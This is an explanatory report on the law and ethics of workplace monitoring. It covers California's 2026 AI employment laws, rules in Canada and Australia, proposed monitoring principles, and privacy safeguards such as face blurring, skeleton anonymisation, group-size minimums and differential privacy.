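### The four laws of September 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed all four laws on the same day. Two began as Assembly bills (AB) and two as Senate bills (SB). Much of what the public read about them during the year described versions that never became law:

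| Law | What it does | What earlier drafts also included | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1883 | Bans AI tools that infer emotions or collect neural data | Limits on facial and gait recognition; cover for contractors; a right for workers to sue | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 947 | Bans discipline or dismissal based only on an automated system | A right for workers to sue | 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Bans monitoring in workplace bathrooms | Locker rooms, changing areas, break rooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias | 1 January 2027 |
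| SB 951 | Adds details about AI to layoff notices | 90 days' notice instead of 60; a threshold of 25 workers | 1 January 2027 |

Of the four bills, only SB 947 sets its own start date. Otherwise, California laws normally take effect the following January, as the law firm Wiley explains in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

**AB 1883** only prohibits employers from using an AI surveillance tool to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Neural data means information from measuring activity in the brain or nerves, and excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data. The enacted text, reproduced in *AB 1883* (2026) on the legislation-tracking website GovBuddy, doesn't mention facial recognition or gait, although the site's own summary above the text still lists both.

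CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows how successive drafts weakened the bill. One draft allowed facial recognition only for unlocking devices and doors. The next banned employers from using it to make inferences about workers for dismissal or discipline. A later draft removed the provisions on facial recognition. Legislators also replaced a ban on AI "capable of" inferring emotions with a ban on using it for that purpose. Under the new wording, an employer can own such a tool if it leaves the feature switched off. This is harder for an inspector to check, because she has to establish how the employer used the software as well as what it can do.

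**SB 947** covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. An employer may not rely solely on this software to discipline or dismiss anyone. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. If that person can't, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the result for the decision. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the worker must then get written notice that software was used this way and can ask for a description of the data about her.

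The packing example shows both the value and the weakness of this rule. Suppose software records Chloe's ten-minute call to her supervisor as idle time, and the employer wants to give her a warning. A reviewer who checks the phone log would find the result misleading and have to discard it. But the law lets the reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who watches only the video would see Chloe standing still for ten minutes and could confirm the misleading result.

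The text doesn't define "primarily", but once the state shows that an employer used such software in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules. The first would be difficult to prove if a manager approved every recommendation within seconds. The law doesn't cover software that only sets schedules, targets or bonuses, unless the result amounts to discipline. A union contract can waive the law's protections if it provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

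Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state has banned discipline or dismissal based solely on software. They also point to an unusual provision that forbids an employer to use software to predict that a worker will exercise her legal rights and then act against her for it. The provision seems to apply only if the employer does both. An employer that predicted which departments were likely to unionise, but punished nobody, might not break SB 947, though it could still break federal labour law.

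**AB 1331** applies to surveillance tools in general, with or without AI. It lets workers leave these devices outside when they go to the bathroom. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), an employer can still require staff to carry an identification badge or personal alarm if it records no sound or video and contains no AI, and can check when someone enters and leaves. The law therefore protects the privacy of what a worker does in the bathroom, but may not stop her employer from working out how long she spent there.

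A draft from July 2025 would have protected five other kinds of space, including break rooms and cafeterias, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. An older California law already bans filming or recording sound in locker rooms and changing rooms. The loss of protection for break rooms matters most, since workers may well discuss their employer there.

**SB 951** has the least to do with monitoring. Employers with at least 75 workers at a site already had to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more of them within a month. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, employers must now also state in the notice how many jobs will be cut, which functions the technology will take over and what type of technology it is. The version that the law firm Fisher Phillips described in *California Bills Would Require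 Human Review of AI Firings and 90-Day Notice* would have given workers an extra month's notice. Neither version would require an employer to disclose that it had trained the replacement software on recordings of its staff.

### AB 1883 applied to three systems

A fatigue camera in a lorry is probably legal. It measures eyelids and head position, which aren't neural data. The law doesn't define "emotional state", but tiredness isn't an emotion in the ordinary sense. Under the law's safety clause, the ban also "does not prohibit an employer from using a workplace surveillance tool to ensure safety".

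That clause matters more for a headband that detects fatigue from brain waves, because it collects neural data. The Assembly committee discussed one such headband, SmartCap, as an example of what the bill was about. An earlier draft allowed safety tools only if they didn't infer emotions or use neural data. The legislature deleted that condition, which suggests that a mining company may now use the headband to keep exhausted people from driving. But the official summary of one draft described safety as an exemption and the final summary doesn't, so a court may have to decide whether this use is legal. An employer could hardly claim a safety purpose for using the headband to check whether accountants were concentrating.

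Scoring a worker's tone of voice is the clearest violation. Software that classifies a call-centre worker as annoyed is inferring her emotional state, and better customer service isn't a safety purpose. Her employer might argue that the software rates how her voice sounds, not how she feels. That distinction is scientifically fair, but labelling the score "empathy" or "frustration" would undermine the argument.

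California's ban also covers inferences from written words, which the EU's ban on emotion recognition does not. An Associated Press report, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), describes the California ban as limited to biometric data, but the enacted text has no such limit. Counting how often a cashier says "thank you" remains legal because it measures her behavior, which needn't reveal her feelings.

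A plain keystroke log is legal too, because counting keys and idle minutes doesn't involve inferring emotions. It would still be legal if the employer added AI to sort the typing into productive and unproductive work, but not if the employer used AI to infer from a worker's typing rhythm that she was stressed or angry. AB 1883 therefore doesn't address one of the most common complaints about monitoring, that software measures work badly, and instead bans a much rarer practice.

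### What supporters and employers argued

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored the four laws, called them the country's strongest protections against AI at work. It told the Assembly committee that software in call centres for the insurers MetLife and Humana had prompted workers to sound happier and showed supervisors who needed the most prompts. The federation argued that such tools may misread people from other cultures, and that employers shouldn't have access to feelings workers haven't chosen to share. The first argument is strong because the scientific support for emotion recognition is weak, and the second would apply even if the software worked perfectly.

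Employers mainly objected that the bills would cover ordinary equipment. A coalition that included TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Grocers Association pointed out that security cameras can't automatically turn off when a strike begins. The coalition also wanted to keep software that detects shouting, calls for help or dangerous driving. Cities and counties had similar worries about key fobs and GPS trackers.

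These objections were reasonable for the April draft, which banned tools that inferred information about workers engaged in legally protected activity. They are much weaker against the final law, because legislators removed that clause and dropped the condition on safety tools. Software that detects shouting could still cause disputes. The safety clause should protect it when it is used to detect cries for help, but probably not when it is used to report bad-tempered employees to their managers.

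The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Farm Bureau objected in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that SB 947 regulates low-risk uses of software. The objection is hard to accept for dismissals but fairer for minor discipline, since a written warning for lateness may now need a human check and a separate notice.

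Amendments in the Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' right to sue from AB 1883, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. Even after that change, the Farm Bureau told its members that the bill would let employees sue. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law. But one sentence in it still mentions an employee recovering a penalty, and another California statute lets workers sue on the state's behalf over many labour violations, so lawyers will probably test whether employees can sue.

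AB 1883's penalties are modest, at most $500 per violation, but the bill doesn't define a violation. A call centre that scored the tone of 300 workers might owe up to $150,000 if each worker counts separately, or $500 if the whole system counts once. The state can also seek punitive damages and a court order to stop the monitoring, and these may worry a large company more.

Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the laws a breakthrough and said there had been "literally no rules of the road" until now (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). She is right that few rules dealt with AI monitoring directly, but her statement overlooks the state's privacy act and its law on warehouse quotas. Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025. This year he also vetoed a bill that would have given public-sector unions 45 days'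 notice before an employer bought or introduced AI affecting their members. California workers gained some protection from particular uses of AI, but no general right to be consulted about it.

### Canada: a policy, but few limits

Ontario has required written policies on electronic monitoring since October 2022. An employer with at least 25 employees on 1 January must have a policy by 1 March and give employees a copy. The policy must state whether the employer monitors staff electronically and, if so, how, in what circumstances and for what purposes. When Burger King brings its headset assistant to Canada, a large Ontario franchise owner will have to describe it in the policy.

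But the rule doesn't give workers a right to refuse monitoring, and it expressly leaves employers free to use the information they collect. A policy would comply even if it said that the headsets rate each cashier and that managers will use the ratings to dismiss people. Employees can complain to the labour ministry about not getting a copy of the policy in time, but not about excessive monitoring.

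Workers elsewhere in Canada may have better protection. The federal privacy act covers staff in federally regulated industries, such as banks, airlines and interprovincial trucking. It allows employers to collect data only for purposes a reasonable person would consider appropriate. In 2022 the federal Privacy Commissioner objected to the trucking company Trimac recording sound in cabs while drivers were off duty.

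British Columbia and Alberta have privacy laws that cover most private employers and require monitoring to be reasonable. In Quebec, someone affected by a fully automated decision can ask for the reasons and present their case to a person who can review the decision. Ontario has no general privacy law for private employers, so its policy rule is the main protection for many non-union workers. Unionised workers can also challenge unreasonable monitoring through arbitration.

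### Australia: from secret cameras to unsafe software

Australia's federal Privacy Act exempts most small businesses. It also exempts other private employers' handling of employee records when this relates directly to the employment, though the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, limited the employee records exemption in *Lee v Superior Wood* (2019).

A Queensland sawmill dismissed Jeremy Lee for refusing to use a new fingerprint scanner to record his attendance. On appeal, the Fair Work Commission held that the Privacy Act's exemption for employee records covers records an employer already has, not the collection of new ones. The company therefore needed Lee's consent, and the commission doubted that consent given under threat of dismissal would have been genuine. It ruled the dismissal unfair. Illinois law, by contrast, allows employers to make such consent a condition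 of employment.

New South Wales regulates monitoring more directly, through its Workplace Surveillance Act 2005. Employers must normally give staff 14 days' written notice of the kind of surveillance, how it will work, when it will start and whether it will be continuous. Cameras must be visible and have signs nearby. The act bans surveillance in toilets and changing rooms, and restricts tracking workers when they are off duty.

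An employer needs a magistrate's permission to monitor employees secretly, and may do so only to find out whether an employee is doing something illegal at work. The Spanish supermarket that hid cameras over its tills would have had to justify them to a magistrate beforehand, whereas European judges assessed its reasons years afterwards. For open monitoring, the act mostly requires notice, so an employer can generally use even a harsh productivity score if it has announced it.

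The state addressed this problem by amending its work-safety law in early 2026. Employers already had to protect workers' mental and physical health as far as was reasonably practicable. The amendments apply that duty specifically to "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI and online platforms that allocate work. Employers must consider whether such a system creates excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, unreasonable surveillance or discrimination.

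Unlike the French judges in the Amazon case, an inspector in New South Wales can ask whether the target itself is unsafe. If warehouse workers can meet their target only by lifting unsafely, the employer may be breaking the law even if it collects very little data and has told everyone about the scanner. The phrase "reasonably practicable" weakens the law because it leaves room to argue about how much slower the work should be.

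Unions and business groups argued most about inspection. The amendments let union officials with a safety permit examine a digital work system when they suspect a breach. Business groups said this could expose trade secrets and personal data, and that existing safety duties already covered software. Unions replied that nobody can investigate an unsafe algorithm without seeing how it sets the pace of work. The unions have the better argument on access, since workers can't observe the settings. The employers' concern about confidentiality justifies rules on what inspectors may copy or disclose.

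Australians are also debating whether the rest of the country should adopt similar rules. In 2025 a parliamentary committee in Victoria recommended requiring employers to show that surveillance is reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and to consult workers before introducing it. Unions want national rules requiring employers to negotiate over AI, while business groups warn of extra costs and of different rules in each state. The federal government's 2024 privacy reforms left the exemption for employee records in place.

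## What principles have been proposed for human-centred monitoring?

Researchers, unions, companies and international bodies have proposed principles for monitoring workers. They agree that an employer should have a legitimate purpose, collect no more than it needs, tell workers what it records, and not quietly reuse the records for something else. They disagree about whether productivity can justify cameras, whether governments should ban some uses outright, and whether workers should be able to block a system.

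"Human-centred" monitoring has no fixed definition, but the term roughly means monitoring that serves workers' interests as well as the employer's and gives workers some say in it. Most of the proposed frameworks are not legally binding, though employers can still follow them where the law only requires notifying workers.

### Who wrote the frameworks, and for whom

In *Do we need watchful eyes on our workers?*, Sebastian, Ehinger and Miller (2025) propose an ethical framework for computer vision at work, which employers use for productivity, safety and security. They argue that cameras need separate treatment because they capture far more visual and personal detail than software that monitors emails or calls. The framework is based on the intent behind a system and on priorities.

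Intent is a sensible place to start because observers can't infer it from the equipment, as the van camera example showed. Employers also have to set priorities in advance because aims can conflict, as when a packer falls behind her target by lifting carefully.

Good intent is hard to check, though, and it can change when a new manager arrives. An outsider can more easily check what the software produces, who receives it and when the employer deletes it. For example, if a company's cameras are only for safety, no manager should receive a list of drivers' idle minutes.

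The oldest of these frameworks is a code of practice on workers' personal data from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. A meeting of experts adopted it in October 1996, and the ILO published it in 1997. The ILO meant the code to guide people who write laws, collective agreements and company policies. It is not a convention or a formal recommendation, as Hendrickx explains in *Protection of workers' personal data* (2022).

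Data protection principles date from a time when people worried mainly about computer databases. Hendrickx, a professor of labour law, points out that they need adjusting for work, because privacy began as a "right to be let alone", whereas employment gives the employer a "right not to leave alone" its workers. The principles he finds in laws around the world include legitimacy, proportionality, openness and access to one's own data. He adds collective rights, which workers exercise through their representatives.

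Unions want those collective rights to be much stronger. UNI Global Union, a federation that represents more than 20 million service workers, published its *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection* in 2017 for unions to "slot into collective bargaining" (UNI Global Union, *10 Principles for Workers’ Data Rights and Privacy*, 2017). The federation rejects consent as a legal basis for processing data at work. It wants a joint body that includes trained shop stewards to govern the data, and it wants platform workers to be able to take their ratings from one app to another.

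The federation's demand that workers and unions be able to "access, influence, edit and delete" data about them is too broad, because it would let a driver erase the video of a crash he caused. In its more detailed text, the federation asks for a right to have data "rectified, blocked or erased". That is closer to ordinary data protection law, and more reasonable if it comes with exceptions for evidence.

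Ai Group (2024), an Australian employers' association, told an inquiry in the state of Victoria that employers who monitor staff generally do so for legitimate and lawful reasons. It still thought the state was right to examine how employers share, store and sell the data.

Vendors have written principles too. Intenseye's *Ethical AI practices for workplace safety* recommends weighing benefits such as accuracy and safety against harms to privacy and data security. This is useful but limited, because the employer may get most of the benefit while workers bear most of the harm. Intenseye also says it tests its AI rigorously, but an error rate would be more informative for a buyer.

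### Advice from psychologists

Tomczak, Lanzo and Aguinis (2018), in *Evidence-based recommendations for employee performance monitoring*, wrote for managers. They advise them to:

- tell employees about the monitoring
- anticipate how employees might react
- use the results for learning, not deterrence
- monitor only behaviour related to work
- fit the system to the organisation and the job

Evidence for openness includes a survey of 537 online workers from various professions, in which those who didn't know whether their employer monitored them reacted worst and reported more lateness, theft and deliberate slowness. In a study of 257 call-centre staff, workers who got no explanation felt most strongly that their managers kept them badly informed.

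However, employers can remind workers about monitoring too often. In an experiment with 108 students doing data entry, constant reminders lowered their sense of control and their satisfaction with the task. Tomczak and colleagues therefore suggest telling employees about monitoring in general without drawing attention to it every time. A light that shows when a camera is recording may make people less comfortable, even if it is the honest choice.

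The advice to use monitoring for learning comes mainly from a survey of 330 sales and service staff at a telecommunications company. Those who thought the monitoring was meant to help them improve were more satisfied and committed than those who thought it was meant to deter them. But satisfied employees may simply assume the best about their employer's motives. Deterrence can also work, as restaurants that caught waiters stealing found, so the advice is better as a general rule than as an absolute.

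Tomczak and colleagues also cite an experiment with 202 undergraduates in which monitoring made skilled people more productive and unskilled people less so. Close monitoring is therefore most likely to harm the work of new recruits, whom employers may be most tempted to monitor.

The fifth recommendation matters most in jobs that need judgement. The online retailer Zappos records how long its customer service staff spend on calls, but it rewards them for spending time with customers rather than for keeping calls short. Staff can then look for an out-of-stock product at other shops without worrying about how long the call takes.

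The main weakness of this approach is that it judges monitoring largely by how employees react. Workers may accept an unfair system because they don't know how it calculates their scores. A manager could follow all five recommendations and have a calmer workforce, but still be collecting data the company has no good reason to hold.

### Eight principles in practice

Eight principles recur across these frameworks, although not every framework includes all of them. Each one rules out some things that employers might otherwise do:

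| Principle | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| A stated and legitimate purpose | Installing cameras first and deciding later what to look for |
| Necessity | Tracking every van because one driver took a detour |
| The least intrusive means | Filming packers to count boxes that a scanner already counts |
| Openness | Calling a camera that records sound a "security system" and saying no more |
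| Worker participation | Presenting a finished system to staff the day before it starts |
| Access to one's own data | Giving a driver a score of 71 but no information about the trips behind it |
| A right to challenge results | Issuing an automatic warning that no manager has the power to withdraw |
| Limits on reuse | Using step counts from a fitness programme to decide whom to promote |

The agreement among these frameworks shows that many people find the principles acceptable, but it is not independent evidence that they work, because the frameworks borrow from one another. UNI Global Union lists the GDPR and a Council of Europe recommendation among its sources, and Hendrickx describes how regional data protection rules have influenced each other.

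A purpose limits monitoring only if it is specific. "Efficiency" would justify recording almost everything, while "finding out why lorries leave the loading bay late" would not justify a camera in the canteen. The employer should also be able to tell when it has achieved the purpose, so that it can switch the system off.

Necessity is about whether to monitor at all. Tomczak and colleagues advise managers to introduce monitoring only if it is crucial to how the organisation functions, because it usually provokes some negative reaction however well they do it.

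People can disagree about which monitoring method is least intrusive. Tomczak and colleagues report that workers find live tracking of their computer use or location more invasive than a later check of their emails. European judges, however, expect an especially good reason for reading the content of messages, and a private email can reveal much more than live tracking. An employer choosing between the two should consider both how workers feel about each method and how much it could reveal about them.

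A right to challenge a result can easily exist in name only. Tomczak and colleagues want employees to be able to voice concerns about a system, but that doesn't give a worker a way to dispute her own score. Even where she can dispute it, "the human might simply end up reviewing the AI's conclusion", an expert quoted by TechTarget warned.

Limits on reusing data matter most when the data was collected to help employees. Castlight Health, a service that large American employers have used, analyses what employees search for and report about their health to guide them to better choices. The same data can predict whether someone is pregnant. Tomczak and colleagues therefore recommend that wellness programmes be voluntary and entirely separate from performance reviews.

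### Is productivity a good enough reason for a camera?

Proposals for human-centred monitoring still allow employers to measure output. Tomczak and colleagues accept productivity as a purpose of monitoring if the system measures quality as well as quantity. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, goes further in *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025). It wants the federal government to use its own purchasing to speed up the adoption of technology that improves safety and productivity.

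UNI Global Union's rule allows employers to use equipment that reveals workers' location, which could include cameras, to protect production or health and safety, or to keep an organisation running efficiently. But monitoring workers can't be the purpose, only an indirect consequence, and it mustn't be continuous. A warehouse could therefore track forklifts to send the nearest one to each job, even though this reveals where the drivers are, but not to find out which driver is slowest.

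The distinction is useful but easy to evade, since an employer can describe almost any ranking of workers as a way to run the warehouse efficiently. Requiring employers to use the least intrusive means is probably a better test. Productivity can justify counting finished work but will rarely justify filming workers, because a till, a scanner or a production count usually gives the employer the information it needs. Workers at the Chinese phone factory produced more behind a curtain, while the factory still counted every phone.

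There will be exceptions, as an employer might need a week of video to work out why a production line keeps jamming. That is much easier to defend than permanent cameras, especially if the workers helped plan the study and nobody uses the video to judge them.

### Should some uses be banned outright?

Tomczak and colleagues suggest ways for managers to make monitoring less harmful, but don't set absolute prohibitions. The Center for Data Innovation wants a federal framework that distinguishes "protective from invasive technologies". It also favours flexible safety rules that focus on results, and an oversight body without regulatory powers.

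Sorting technologies this way works for gas detectors, which protect workers and reveal little about them, but it works badly for cameras. Changing a camera's software settings can turn it from protective to invasive, so rules would have to cover how devices are used as well as the devices themselves.

UNI Global Union seems undecided about biometric data. It states in a heading that such data "must be exempt", but in the text below it allows employers to collect the data if they add safeguards and have no less intrusive option. The text is more sensible than the heading, because a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses may have a good reason to check fingerprints at the door.

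The case for a ban is strongest for software that infers emotions, which the EU and California have already restricted. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of research on AI and workplace safety, says that systems focused on workers' emotional lives are especially likely to invade privacy. It mentions monitoring groups instead of individuals as one measure. This would reduce the harm to any one person, but if the software can't reliably tell what each worker feels, averaging its guesses may not accurately show how the team feels.

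A ban also saves workers from arguing about proportionality one employer at a time, which few have the means to do. However, it may block a beneficial use that nobody had foreseen. Bans therefore make more sense for specific uses where the benefit is doubtful and the intrusion severe, such as emotion scores or cameras in toilets, than for a whole technology such as computer vision.

### Consultation or a veto

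The proposals disagree most sharply about who decides. Tomczak and colleagues advise managers to listen to employees' concerns and adapt the system "if feasible", which leaves the decision with the manager. UNI Global Union wants workers to be able to call for a veto when they suspect that monitoring would violate their privacy or dignity. The employer would then have to prove in writing that it wouldn't, and would still need the workers' approval.

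A parliamentary committee in New South Wales criticised laws that let employers simply announce surveillance, with no way for workers to negotiate or challenge it, according to Swinburne's *Does your employer have to tell if they’re spying on you* (2023). In the Australian Capital Territory, by contrast, employers must consult workers in good faith. The Human Technology Institute (2026), at the University of Technology Sydney, is developing a law reform proposal to protect workers' human rights.

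Some critics think consultation can make monitoring look better than it is. *The internet of things deployed for occupational health and safety purposes*, a qualitative study based partly on interviews, calls consultation sessions and requests for consent inadequate protection for vulnerable employees. An employer that can go ahead without workers' agreement has little reason to change an expensive system it has already chosen.

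But a veto can harm workers too. Suppose 30 forklift drivers and ten pickers, who collect goods on foot, vote on cameras that would warn drivers about people in their path. The drivers might reject the cameras because they don't want to be filmed, even though the pickers are the ones who could be crushed. A majority could also approve a system that treats a few people badly. The union's principles don't explain how workers would vote or who would settle these conflicts.

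When employers and workers disagree about a safety system, it seems better to let an independent party decide than either side, much as a conciliation board settles disputes between German employers and works councils. A worker veto is easier to defend when the system's only purpose is to make people work faster, because the employer would lose some output if workers refused, but nobody would be in greater danger.

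### Cameras for forklifts, then for idle times

In this invented example, a warehouse has had several near misses at six places where forklifts cross a walkway. Its managers want cameras that sound an alarm when a person and a forklift approach each other.

The intent is clearly to protect people, and the purpose is specific enough to test because the company can count near misses before and after. The company then considers whether cameras are necessary at each crossing. It finds that barriers and a new walkway would remove four of the crossings, which protects people better than any alarm, so it needs cameras at only two.

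The least intrusive version points at the floor of the crossing, doesn't identify anyone and sounds the alarm on the spot. It saves a 20-second clip only when a person and a forklift come within two metres of each other. The company can't make the system voluntary, since a camera can't film only the people who agreed to it. So it has to consult the whole group instead, and it asks both drivers and pickers. They point out that one crossing gets crowded at every shift change, when the alarm would sound constantly.

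Staff also need a clear notice. The *Privacy & Surveillance Notice* on the Maritime Union of Australia's website is one example. It says that cameras run continuously to detect hazards, such as people near restricted zones, and alert supervisors. Video is generally not stored unless a safety event needs review or there is another reason, such as a legal or contractual requirement. The exception for contracts is weak because an employer could sign a contract with its vendor that requires storage. The warehouse would do better to state a fixed limit on storage and promise that any driver involved in a near miss can see the clip and explain, for instance, that a stack of pallets blocked her view.

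Suppose a company installs cameras for driver safety. Three months later, deliveries are leaving late, and a manager asks for each driver's idle time from the same cameras. The new report would cost almost nothing because the cameras are already there. *The Slippery Slope to Function Creep*, from CAIDE, a research centre at the University of Melbourne, is about this kind of drift from safety tools to performance monitoring.

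The request still needs to be checked against the principles from the beginning, because its purpose is to judge drivers rather than protect them. Finding the cause of late deliveries is legitimate, but the company doesn't need video to do it, because the warehouse's stock system already records when a driver collects and drops off each pallet.

Ranking drivers by idle time in the video would also give the wrong result. Suppose two drivers each pass the crossings 90 times in a shift. One stops for ten seconds each time to check for people, which adds up to 15 minutes of "idle" time. The other pauses for two seconds each time, or three minutes in total. The ranking would favour the less careful driver, and the careful one would soon learn to stop checking. If safety has priority, the company should refuse the request even if every measurement is accurate.

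UNI Global Union would require the company to tell workers before it changed the cameras' purpose, and would rule out a system meant to monitor individual drivers. But Tomczak and colleagues' advice could allow the request if the company explained the change, used the results for coaching and had no less invasive option. The distinction between protective and invasive technologies doesn't help much here, because the cameras themselves are the same.

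It would be better for the manager to ask for the total time all forklifts spend waiting at each crossing over a month. If one crossing accounts for most of the delay, the company could move the walkway, which might make deliveries faster and the crossing safer. The manager should still tell the drivers about the new use of the data, and leave out any shift with only one driver, because the total would reveal that driver's waiting time.

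Discipline is a harder case. *Behind the good of digital tools for occupational safety and health*, a review of ethical problems with workplace sensors, describes taxi companies that use sensors to detect speeding and fatigue. These help prevent crashes, but the companies can also use them to find and fire poor drivers. In the warehouse, removing a driver who repeatedly ignores the alarm would serve the original purpose, and the pickers would probably support it. But if any clip could lead to a disciplinary warning, drivers would have a reason to avoid the two crossings with cameras and take a riskier route. Before it switches the cameras on, the company should decide which conduct can lead to discipline and tell the drivers. It should use all other clips only for coaching.

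## Which safeguards put the principles into practice, and do they work?

Some technical safeguards limit what employers can learn about individual workers, though several protect less than their names suggest. Organisational safeguards, such as advance notice and human review, often make people more willing to accept monitoring. Researchers have less often tested whether these safeguards prevent errors or stress, and people can accept monitoring without being protected. In one experiment, letting people correct an algorithm made them more willing to use it but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

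### Deleting, blurring or replacing the video

A camera can analyse video on the device and delete each frame immediately, sending out only a label or an alert. Nobody can then leak the footage or search it years later for something else. But deletion doesn't limit what the software infers. The camera can still report that Chloe, the packer who phoned her supervisor, was idle for ten minutes, and there is no footage she could use to dispute the report. The vendor could also use a software update to change what the camera sends, and nobody in the warehouse would see a difference.

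Short retention involves a similar trade-off. If an employer deletes clips after seven days but issues warnings at the end of the month, most workers will have no video left to challenge the warnings. It would be better to delete clips quickly unless someone disputes them. The time limit should also cover scores, because an employer that deletes video after a week but keeps idle-time totals for three years still has the data that affects promotions.

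Face blurring protects workers from strangers who see the video, but much less from people who know them. A supervisor can recognise a colleague by her build or her jacket, and the shift rota shows who was at bench 3 at ten o'clock. The software can also miss a face, and one unblurred frame may be enough to identify someone.

Pose-only video replaces the whole picture with a moving stick figure. This hides clothing, skin colour and facial expressions, but still shows body proportions and the way a person moves. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021) reports that software could identify people from such stick figures with about 80% accuracy and classify their gender with 87% accuracy.

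Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tried to remove these clues by slightly shifting the joints in every frame. They tested the method on recordings of 40 people, so a random guess would be right 2.5% of the time:

| Skeleton data | How the attacker trained the identification software | Clips matched to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Original | On original skeletons | 75.4% |
| Altered | On original skeletons | about 10% |
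| Altered | On altered skeletons | 43.4% |
| Altered | On altered skeletons, with the strongest software tested | 49.3% |

The protection looks excellent against an attacker who doesn't know about the alteration but much weaker against one who does. Carr and colleagues conclude that their method "reduces identity leakage; it does not anonymize". They also cite research showing that tests of face and gait anonymisation often assume an uninformed attacker, so a buyer has reason to ask what kind of attacker the vendor tested against.

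An employer attempting this attack could get the labelled recordings it needs to train the software by matching old video with clock-in times. Forty people is a realistic number for one shift. Identification would probably be harder in a real warehouse, where shelves hide people's legs, but the employer could use the rota to narrow down the candidates.

The alteration also makes the software less accurate for honest users. Software retrained on the altered skeletons recognised 83.9% of actions, compared with 89.1% on the originals. Without retraining, software recognised only 37%, so an employer couldn't add the method to an existing system without retraining it.

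Depth sensors and radar can detect falls, or someone standing too close to a machine, without taking ordinary pictures or recording a recognisable face. A depth sensor measures the distance to each point in a scene, while radar bounces radio waves off people and objects. But a depth sensor can produce the same identifiable skeletons, and *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* warns that better sensors preserve more detail of how people move. Some radar can also pick up breathing, which an employer has little reason to know about. At a forklift crossing, a sensor that registers only that something has crossed a light beam may be enough, and it would collect far less information.

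### How a group average can reveal one person

Many employers could use team figures instead of individual ones. A common safeguard is a minimum group size, below which the software shows no figures. The following invented example shows how this safeguard can fail.

A company reports average idle time only for groups of at least four. On Monday, its dashboard shows that a team of five averaged 24 idle minutes a day in March. On Tuesday one member, Farah, moves to another team, and the dashboard recalculates the March average for the four people who remain.

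| March report | People | Average idle time | Total (people × average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Farah leaves | 5 | 24 min | 120 min |
| After Farah leaves | 4 | 20 min | 80 min |

The difference between the totals is 40 minutes, which is Farah's own average. Both reports followed the rule, but anyone who saw both can work out her figure.

A minimum of five would have blocked Tuesday's report, but the same subtraction works when a team shrinks from 30 to 29. Rounding helps more in large teams. If the dashboard rounds averages to the nearest minute, Farah's figure must lie between 35.5 and 44.5 minutes. In the team of 30, the range would be almost an hour wide. The company could also fix each month's report when the month ends, so that later membership changes don't trigger a recalculation. It would still have to check that nobody can subtract the other teams' totals from the department's.

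Differential privacy is a more general defence. It adds random noise to the published figures to limit how much any one person's data can change the chance of any published result. Adding or removing one person can multiply or divide that chance by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72 and the designer chooses ε (epsilon). With ε set to 1, no result is more than about 2.72 times as likely with Farah's data as without it.

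To decide how much noise to add, the company first limits how much one person can affect the total. If it counts at most 60 idle minutes per person, Farah can change the total by at most 60. The standard method then adds or subtracts a random amount that averages 60 divided by ε, which is 60 minutes here. Someone who repeated the subtraction would now miss Farah's true figure by 90 minutes on average, which makes the attempt useless.

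The noise also makes the report nearly useless to an honest manager. Adding 60 minutes of noise to the total shifts the average for five people by 12 minutes, when the true average is only 24. For a site with 500 workers, the same noise shifts the average by about seven seconds. Differential privacy therefore suits figures for a whole site or company better than figures for a small team.

Repeated reports weaken the guarantee because the values of ε add up. Two reports with an ε of 1 give a combined limit of e², or about 7.4. After 20 daily reports the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which guarantees almost nothing. To prevent this, the company would have to add more noise to each report or publish fewer reports.

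Even perfect protection for individuals doesn't protect the group. A manager who learns that the night shift is slower can raise everyone's target without knowing who was slow.

### Microsoft removes the names

Microsoft's Productivity Score, which measured how organisations used Microsoft's office programs, is an early case of a vendor adopting group reporting under pressure. A preview version listed employees by name with their actions over 28 days. According to ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*, these included how many days someone had sent emails, used chat or mentioned colleagues in messages.

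After about a week of criticism, Microsoft (2020) announced on 1 December that it would remove the names. Five of the tool's eight measures, including communication, meetings and teamwork, would show figures only for the whole organisation. The other three, which covered the condition of apps, networks and devices, would keep device identifiers so that technical staff could fix faults. Since a work laptop usually has one user, those staff could probably still work out whose laptop kept crashing, but that reveals much less about a person than a record of their emails.

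The change went further than a minimum group size, because managers couldn't compare small teams either. It also applied to every customer, including employers who might have preferred to keep the names. When a product doesn't display individual figures, privacy doesn't depend on managers obeying a company policy against looking at them. But the promise covered only Productivity Score, not other records an employer might hold. The case shows that public criticism can change a product quickly, but not whether employees were less stressed afterwards.

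### What workers fear and ask for

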